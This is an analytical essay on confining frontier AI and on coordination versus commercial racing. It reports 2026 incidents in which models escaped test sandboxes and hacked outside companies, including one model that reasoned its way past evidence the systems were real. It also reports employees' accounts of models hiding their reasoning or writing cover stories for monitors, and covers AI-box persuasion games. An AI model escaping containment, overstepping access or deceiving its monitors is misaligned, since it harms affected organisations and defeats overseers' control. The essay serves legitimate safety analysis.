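In July Anthropic considered the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were simulated. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that account. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcripts and restarted the models from various points. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring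 than it did in July, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration and two kinds of misaligned behaviour: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the task.

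A fifth case, which Anthropic counts separately, supports this revised view. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake does not explain the behaviour.

### Meta and Google

Meta's incident became public in early August. The company told reporters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). People familiar with the matter said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had changed the other company's internal systems, as Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During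 Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta says this was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

Google's incident happened in May, but the public learned of it on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it and Google confirmed the details. During another of Irregular's tests, a Gemini model got onto the internet and into protected systems at three companies, using login details it had guessed or found in public, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Kerns writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) that the model reportedly took no information from them. Irregular says it notified all the affected AI companies in late July, which would mean Google knew for about seven weeks before the story came out.

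Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had accessed a real company. That may be true, but Anthropic made a similar statement about its research model in July and had to qualify it heavily after studying the transcripts. Neither Meta nor Google has described a comparably thorough investigation, so misaligned behaviour may have played a larger part in their cases than their statements suggest.

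Anthropic's four incidents and those at Meta and Google all happened in tests that Irregular had built or run, so they are closer to one fault that several customers shared than to six separate failures of confinement. But models from three different developers did much the same thing when they found the same open connection.

### OpenAI's pauses and the move offline

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Another reason for caution was that OpenAI had concluded on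 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the level it classes as critical.

The new rules require stronger sandboxes for any program a model writes. OpenAI designed the network controls so that breaking one barrier is not enough to reach the internet, and it removed shared services of the kind the agents had misused. It also uses its own models to attack these boundaries continuously to find flaws. Monitoring now covers all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, questions the SL5 draft leaves open.

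OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. It says the engineering work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not give a figure.

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI published these rules, an agent escaped confinement again. The model was in training, working on a task that involved searching the web. OpenAI had directed the model's traffic to a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and had also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a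 model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

OpenAI stopped that run at once and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Hours before announcing the wider pause, it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, agents found keys to Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Mills reports that OpenAI agents also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

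OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, counting from the run that OpenAI stopped on 20 September. If the wider pause began when OpenAI announced it, it lasted less than a week.

Later in October OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training, as Campbell reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). Models now train in offline environments, with stored web content in place of the live internet. This is the largest step any of these companies has announced towards the isolated network described in the SL5 draft. But the agent that got out on 20 September was already working with stored web content, so the new policy will help only if the machines holding that content have no usable route to the internet.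 Ensuring that requires careful network design and constant checking.

The remaining gap was that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, did not combine the safeguards for training with those for release. In August the company promised to revise the framework to combine them. In November a spokesperson said OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the release of its models.

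### What Anthropic and Google changed

Anthropic paused third-party hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that work was still on hold when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. It admitted there that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

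It has since added a program that watches for attempts to leave a test environment or unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic reviewed its own recent tests, it found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, though without compromising anything outside.

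Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before each test that the sandbox is sealed. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses first, under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot succeed within the rules is more likely to look for a way around them. Anthropic advises them to phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("you have no internet access"), since a description may turn out to be false.

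Much of Anthropic's work on this had started before the July disclosures. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults such as rewarding cheating. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic has published no equivalent of OpenAI's 20 percent figure, but moving so many engineers suggests that the work took substantial resources.

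The attention to faulty tasks has some experimental support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, and it was also willing to tamper with its own rewards. Neither the company's public models nor the same model before the extra training behaved as badly in the same simulations. This fits OpenAI's finding that cheating had increased during training, and it suggests that some apparent confinement problems begin with carelessly designed rewards.

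The two companies disagreed in August about whether to stop. Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if staff followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The risk report also described a stronger model, called only "Model 2", which Anthropic used heavily for programming, agent work and producing data but had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

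Google has described a much smaller response. Adkins said Google made sure the three companies knew what had happened, and that it worked with its testing partner to change the partner's procedures. Irregular says it fixed all known problems weeks before the story broke. Both remedies concern the test environment, although Adkins also said the events showed how important it is to train models to act responsibly.

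### Missing engineering, or models that outrun it?

Many security specialists see the 2026 incidents as a series of familiar mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has audited safety systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She said OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, because it could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often use air gaps to isolate their safety systems. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide how such cases turn out.

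The details largely support them. Nobody had checked whether Irregular's test environment was sealed, and Claude then got into real companies through weak passwords and other basic flaws. OpenAI left its monitoring off and failed to follow up the warning signs in May. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Some people at OpenAI told Mills they considered the Hugging Face incident a one-off, because the test was unusual and the company has since added controls.

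The opposing view is that supplying the missing engineering will not be enough. OpenAI had tested the July sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining several unknown flaws. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening for a while and that the company always tried to repair the flaws, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Anthropic had earlier warnings too. In April it disclosed that an internal Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

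Monitoring also has weaknesses. When Anthropic ran several new monitors over the transcripts of its incidents, its live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation.

People who think the models are advancing faster than the safeguards can also point to the number of incidents. Mills's sources said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had taken problematic steps. That number includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the cases are not known to have caused harm. It also reflects how much testing the companies do, since a problem that occurs in 1 percent of a million runs produces 10,000 incidents.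 Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests where it could not complete the task any other way.

Taken one at a time, the incidents fit the engineering explanation better, because each involved a defect that a careful team could have found. The escape on 20 September is the hardest to explain this way. OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences, and had stopped important work to do so, yet it still missed a gap that an agent found. However, every environment that failed in 2026 had some network path to the outside. The year's record is therefore strong evidence against relying on filters and settings to close such a path, but almost no evidence about a facility that has none.

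### What employees told Axios in November

The most pessimistic account of current practice is Mills's Axios report of 24 November, which relies on unnamed sources. They described employees' doubts that the strongest internal models can be contained or safely released. They said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that happens often, it weakens the safeguard that both companies expanded most after July. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to deceive them, and that many of the methods used so far would then stop working. Others feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several employees thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

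OpenAI replied with the statement about new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic answered that its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. It said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that its internal models are hard to control. That is weak confirmation, since companies often avoid disputing anonymous claims. The sources may also be more worried than their colleagues, because employees satisfied with their company's precautions have less reason to talk to a reporter. But the account agrees with much of what the companies had already published under their own names, including Anthropic's admission that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe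 as it later found in Mythos 5.

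## Could confinement hold a system more capable than its keepers?

Long before today's models were built, people feared that AI systems smarter than humans would deceive their monitors. Even if engineers removed every network path of the kind that failed in 2026 and built the facility described in the SL5 draft without a mistake, people would still have to read the system's output and decide what to do about it. The system might understand both the subject and its readers better than the readers do.

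People have a poor record of guessing what machines will never do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recalls confident predictions that no machine would invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. Fox trusts only two such limits: a machine cannot break the laws of physics, and it can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute with unlimited time and memory. If Fox is right, a barrier that relies on physics, such as a missing cable, deserves more confidence than one that relies on the system failing to find a flaw, though no comparable law protects the people who read the system's answers.

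### The price of a useful answer

A system is safest when it cannot communicate with its keepers at all. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this extreme with a superintelligence inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, where it would provide none of the benefits its owners built it for. The paper also reports Bostrom's view that even a minimal communication channel makes it impossible to fully guarantee safety.

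Suppose a confined system proposes a new heart drug, with a recipe for making it and an explanation of how it works. Chemists can confirm that the recipe produces the right molecule. Doctors can test the drug on cells, on animals and then on 3,000 patients. If none of those patients suffers a particular serious harm, the doctors can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of that harm is below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly three divided by the number of patients). If ten million people then take the drug, it could still harm up to 10,000 of them.

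Regulators accept that gap for drugs that people design because nobody has arranged for the side effects to fall outside the trial. A system with aims of its own, and a much better grasp of biology than its checkers, could pick a molecule whose harm takes fifteen years to appear. Its explanation of the choice would also affect which tests the doctors think are worth running. The keepers could discard the explanation, enlarge the trial or wait fifteen years, but each precaution would make the system less useful. Still, picking one promising molecule out of millions is worth a lot, even if the checks take as long as they do today.

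The trade-off is less severe when an answer is much easier to check than to find. A formal mathematical proof is about the best case, because a short program can check every step, whatever the author's motives. Advice on strategy is near the other extreme, since people mostly learn whether it was good by following it. A method for training the next model is closer to strategy than to proof, because it may raise every test score and also give the successor aims that no existing test would reveal. Yampolskiy's one-bit answers avoid this problem only by ruling out training methods as outputs.

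Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist whom Babcock and colleagues cite among the sceptics, thought confinement must fail in the long run. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than he does. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the captors. Vinge argued that over several such years, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free.

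But the captors don't have to act on the advice at the prisoner's speed. They can put it aside for a month, ask people who have never dealt with the prisoner to work out the answer independently, or use only the parts they understand. The prisoner also can't learn much about captors he has hardly observed just by thinking fast. These defences are real, but they require patience, and a company may not have much patience if it expects a rival to release something similar next month.

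### The gatekeeper games

The usual evidence that people are the weak point comes from role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and won three of five games. He won both games in 2002. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he describes three more, which he played after people began to offer him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

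Other players have also had mixed results. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, a player known as Tuxedage describes winning a game, then playing two more to find out whether the win was luck or skill, and losing both.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that the winning argument would not have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from studying the argument and training gatekeepers to resist it. He has said only that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

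Some rules favour the AI player. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not stop early or consult friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer in exchange for release, the AI player can say it has provided one, and the game treats the cure as real. Other conditions make the task harder than it might be for a real AI. The AI player is a human with one evening rather than months, may not offer real money, and cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release.

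Five games would prove little even under perfect rules. Three wins in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. He thought the high-stakes players were merely curious, which might explain his two losses. He may also have lost because someone who stands to lose $5,000 has a reason to refuse that no argument inside the game can remove. A real gatekeeper would have much stronger reasons to refuse, but might also have real reasons to agree, such as a sick child whom the system offers to cure.

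The games do show that someone firmly resolved to say no can be persuaded over a text channel, but they give no useful estimate of how often this would happen. They also leave out the danger in the drug example. Under the rules, a gatekeeper who accepts a complicated blueprint from the AI still wins, even if building the device could obviously free the AI.

A well-run facility would not depend on one custodian. If two custodians each had an independent 1 percent chance of giving in, both would give in only once in 10,000 attempts. The chances would probably not be independent, since an argument that convinces one custodian may well convince a colleague with the same training. It also seems more likely that confinement would loosen gradually, without the model having to ask for release. A researcher with a deadline would make requests that each looked reasonable, first for a longer session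 for the model, then for a faster link, then for one more tool.

### What the halting problem rules out

A different objection would apply even to gatekeepers who never gave in. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure could reliably tell a harmful superintelligence from a harmless one. The paper first circulated as a draft in 2016 and attracted a lot of press coverage when a journal published it in January 2021.

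The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, which would make the prediction wrong.

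Now suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker, Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any data D, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running R on D will harm people. Choose any program T with input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm with two steps:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Do something that is certain to harm people.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops, so asking the checker whether HaltHarm is harmful reveals whether T stops, for every T and I. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so none can exist. If T were a search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, for example, the checker would have to settle the conjecture before it could answer.

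Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that at least one thing it can do harms people. Guaranteeing that it is safe would then mean checking every possible program.

The proof supports much less than the title suggests. The 2021 version assumes that the system is already perfectly contained, and addresses whether people could then verify that it is safe to let out. The proof even depends on isolation, because the first step of HaltHarm is harmless only if T cannot affect anything outside. The result rules out a perfect safety test, but has no bearing on whether containment would hold.

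The inspector also has to avoid errors in both directions, because Alfonseca and colleagues define control as blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. An inspector who can answer "not sure" and keep the gate shut in those cases does not have to solve the halting problem. That inspector will turn away some harmless programs, so caution again makes the system less useful. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues concede a related point, that in practice the error rate can at best be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

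The main published reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the theorem concerns a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers want assurance about a particular one. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have likewise proved that particular operating systems meet their specifications, helped by writing the code so that others could check it. CSER also rejects the added assumption, since developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. People could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper too, but they have reasons for choosing what to work on.

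Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They agree that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a system under such restrictions could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can build a system general enough to be worth having and still restricted enough to check, a question the halting problem does not settle.

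One of their own examples shows how far case-by-case checking can go and how slow it can be. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, out of all programs of a certain size. No general method can identify busy beavers. For a very simple kind of computer, with programs of ten instructions, researchers found the leading candidate in 1989. It runs for 47,176,870 steps. Alfonseca and colleagues noted in 2016 that about 40 other programs were still unresolved. In 2024, 35 years after the candidate was found, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the last of them and proved that the 1989 program is the busy beaver.

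Fox doubts the impossibility claim on more technical grounds. Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that they take to mean that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a property that some programs have and others lack. They conclude that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox builds a separate formal theory of machine traits and finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a procedure could decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Some traits may still be undecidable, so the answer depends on the exact trait in question.

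Current frontier models are still hard to check. Nobody designed their weights to be verified, and a model doing research constantly writes and runs new programs, which is close to what Alfonseca and colleagues assume. CSER accepts that a complex system may be unpredictable in practice even if no theorem rules out predicting it. Verifying the barrier is more promising than verifying the model. A program that limits an enclave's output to 10 kilobytes per second can be short and simple, and engineers could try to prove that it enforces this limit whatever the model does. Such a proof would cover the program's code, but not the chip it runs on or the person who reads the output.

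### What the delay is for

The more careful advocates of confinement claim only that it gives people time to find a permanent solution. Yampolskiy takes this view, and Alfonseca and colleagues report that he also thinks people should never let the confined AI out. The permanent solution he hopes for would then presumably be a different system, since no amount of good behaviour in confinement would justify releasing this one.

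Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is not a long-term answer. They want to use it to test systems meant to have two properties. One is value learning, in which a system learns what people value and acts to further it. The other is corrigibility, which means that the system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. A system with both would not need a container, but based on experience with software, they think developers are very unlikely to get this right the first time.

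Bostrom also regards boxing as a temporary aid, to use alongside motivation selection, his term for giving the system acceptable aims. Turchin considers boxing a low-quality solution that may still stop some treacherous systems, and thinks that many layers of it together might hold a roughly human-level AI but not a superintelligence.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on which work it delays. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a superintelligence safe would take six years of research at today's pace, and building one would take four. If confinement makes all research take twice as long, the superintelligence arrives in eight years instead of four, but safety work takes twelve and still finishes too late. If confinement halves only the pace of capability work, safety work finishes two years before the superintelligence arrives. Actual confinement could easily slow safety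 work more than capability work, because the SL5 design gives researchers who study a model's internal workings only slow, indirect access to its weights. A confined project would have to deliberately give safety researchers priority.

The confined system must also improve slowly enough for tests to keep up. Babcock and colleagues contrast a soft takeoff, in which capabilities grow gradually and people can learn from experiments as they do, with a hard takeoff, in which capabilities rise sharply after some critical point. Confinement is much more useful in a soft takeoff, since in a hard one the barriers could be out of date within days. Even gradual growth could bring surprises, since a system that overtakes people may find plans it could not find before.

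Containment can protect test records from tampering and, as Babcock and colleagues add, keep the system from disabling its tripwires or finding out what they are. But it cannot make the system behave during laboratory tests as it would outside. If researchers cannot tell sincere good behaviour from strategic good behaviour, ten more years of testing may increase their confidence without making them any safer.

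Delay could even make matters worse if people learn only from escapes. If the barriers are bound to fail eventually, stronger ones merely postpone the first failure until the system is more capable and does more damage. On this view, the industry was fortunate to have its 2026 incidents with models that did limited harm. But barriers with good monitoring also record failed attempts, and a project that investigates each one as seriously as a real escape can learn the same lessons with less harm. The argument would still apply to a project that took failed attempts as proof that the barriers work.

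The delay also has to apply to more than one developer. If a rival without such barriers can build an equally capable system a year later, the confined project gains at most a year.

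## Why replace commercial competition with a coordinated effort?

Confinement costs a company money, but its main drawback is delay. In a facility built to the SL5 draft, staff must wait for code to be approved, for data to be screened, and for a new model's test results before giving it more access. A rival that skips these steps can release a comparable model sooner. The central argument for coordination is that a developer in a race cannot accept these delays, so it will confine its models less than it would if its rivals had to wait too.

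Delaying a frontier model by even a few weeks matters financially. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explained in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that companies earn back much of the enormous cost of training in the few months after release, before better models appear and profit margins shrink. Ball was worried about delays imposed by the government, but a delay for confinement would cost just as much. Schneier (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, adds that the best models are nearly interchangeable, and that open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind them. Suppose a model would stay at the frontier for five months, but confinement holds it back for two of them while rivals keep to their schedules. The company loses two-fifths of its best earning period and still pays the full cost of training.

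If every developer accepted the same delay, none would lose ground, but each would do even better by hurrying while the others waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to countries as well as companies. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), government officials could accept a risk above 10 percent of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival would be worse.

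### The "racing to the precipice" model

The best-known formal version of this argument is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model uses six quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI.
- *µ* (mu) is the highest possible capability. Each team's *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, so a high *µ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
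- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- *Δ* (delta) is the leader's lead, the difference in capability between the best team and the second best.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Any safety a team adds therefore reduces its speed by an equal amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

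Suppose all capabilities are public, and the leader has chosen safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore better for the second team when *s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *s* > *Δ*/*e*. The leader can choose a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is greater than 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

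With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the race ends in disaster three times out of four. If enmity falls to 0.25 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to one in five. The leader can be more careful because the second team now minds less if it loses, and so is less willing to take risks.

The formula means that a company considering confinement can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and a lead of a few months does not allow much caution. It also means that a longer lead or less enmity would make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects.

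They also work out what happens when teams know less about each other. With enmity at 1 and *µ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally make a disaster more likely. When capabilities are public, this is partly because the leader in a crowded field tends to have a close rival. But more teams can reduce the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

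The surprising result is that information about teams' capabilities tends to increase the danger. A leader that knows a rival is close gives up safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak gives up safety to catch up. It is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

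The model leaves out a good deal. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot react to what the others do, and all teams have the same level of enmity toward each other. Only the winner's finished AI can cause a disaster, which excludes incidents like those of 2026, when AI models escaped during training and testing. Safety never attracts customers, research never makes it easier, and a delay in AI's arrival harms nobody. The model clearly describes one incentive, but the percentages in the table are not forecasts.

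### Races in which developers can react

Newer models let developers respond to each other over time, which changes some of the conclusions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last. If the risk is high enough, racing permanently is against the firms' own interest, and they hold back without a merger or a law.

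In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about rivals makes restraint easier to sustain, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because firms in the earlier model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to deter cheating. Real companies choose repeatedly, so I expect openness to help on balance. At present, though, the leading companies keep their strongest models internal, which makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

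*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition shortens the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much computing power goes to capability research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent.

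The figures of 18 months and 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge building up over time and making every later system less dangerous. Gan shows that if the danger comes only from having advanced AI in use, and is the same at every level of capability, a slower path increases the total risk because the dangerous period lasts longer.

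The companies race partly for the commercial prize of arriving early and partly because each bears only part of the risk it creates. In Gan's main case, the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and coordination, averaged over the two orders in which the reasons can be removed. Requiring every company to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because each still gains as much from being early. This supports a joint project that shares its profits over one that only shares safety rules.

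Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But a secure project is supposed to keep such findings from getting out. Members could share them privately with each other, but this would weaken only the race among members.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. The researchers predicted more caution when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but did not find it. Later analysis of 338 participants found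 that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and suggested that falling behind had a similar effect. This is modest support for the race models, because the later analysis was not planned in advance and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

### Fewer models to guard, shared research and the ability to stop

Coordination could also reduce the number of dangerous models to guard. Suppose five companies each hold a model that could do great harm if it got out, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of letting its model escape or be stolen. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A single project with equally good defences would have a 10 percent chance, and it could spend the five companies' combined security budget on one set of defences. That advantage would shrink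 if the single project attracted more determined attackers.

Rivals also repeat each other's safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic each found signs in 2026 that rewarding a model for cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour later. They could have shared such findings without a joint project, and both published a good deal, but competition limits what they will share because safety methods are often commercially valuable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI overall. One of his examples is training on human feedback, which was also key to the first AI assistants. A company that shares such a method helps its competitors make better products. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, racing would also make it harder for the United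 States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

The third benefit is the ability to stop without losing to a rival. OpenAI's experience shows how easily work moves around a restriction. In August, it moved its Astra models into more secure computing environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply that Astra models had used about a quarter of the computing and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

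The restriction still mattered because it applied to the models OpenAI was most worried about. But if work can move so quickly within one company, customers and researchers can also move from a company that stops to one that doesn't. A limit that covered all the main developers would leave them fewer alternatives.

### What the competitors said in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted it in full the next day, when it had 1,224 signatures. The signers warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow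 down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers were asking for the ability to slow down later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

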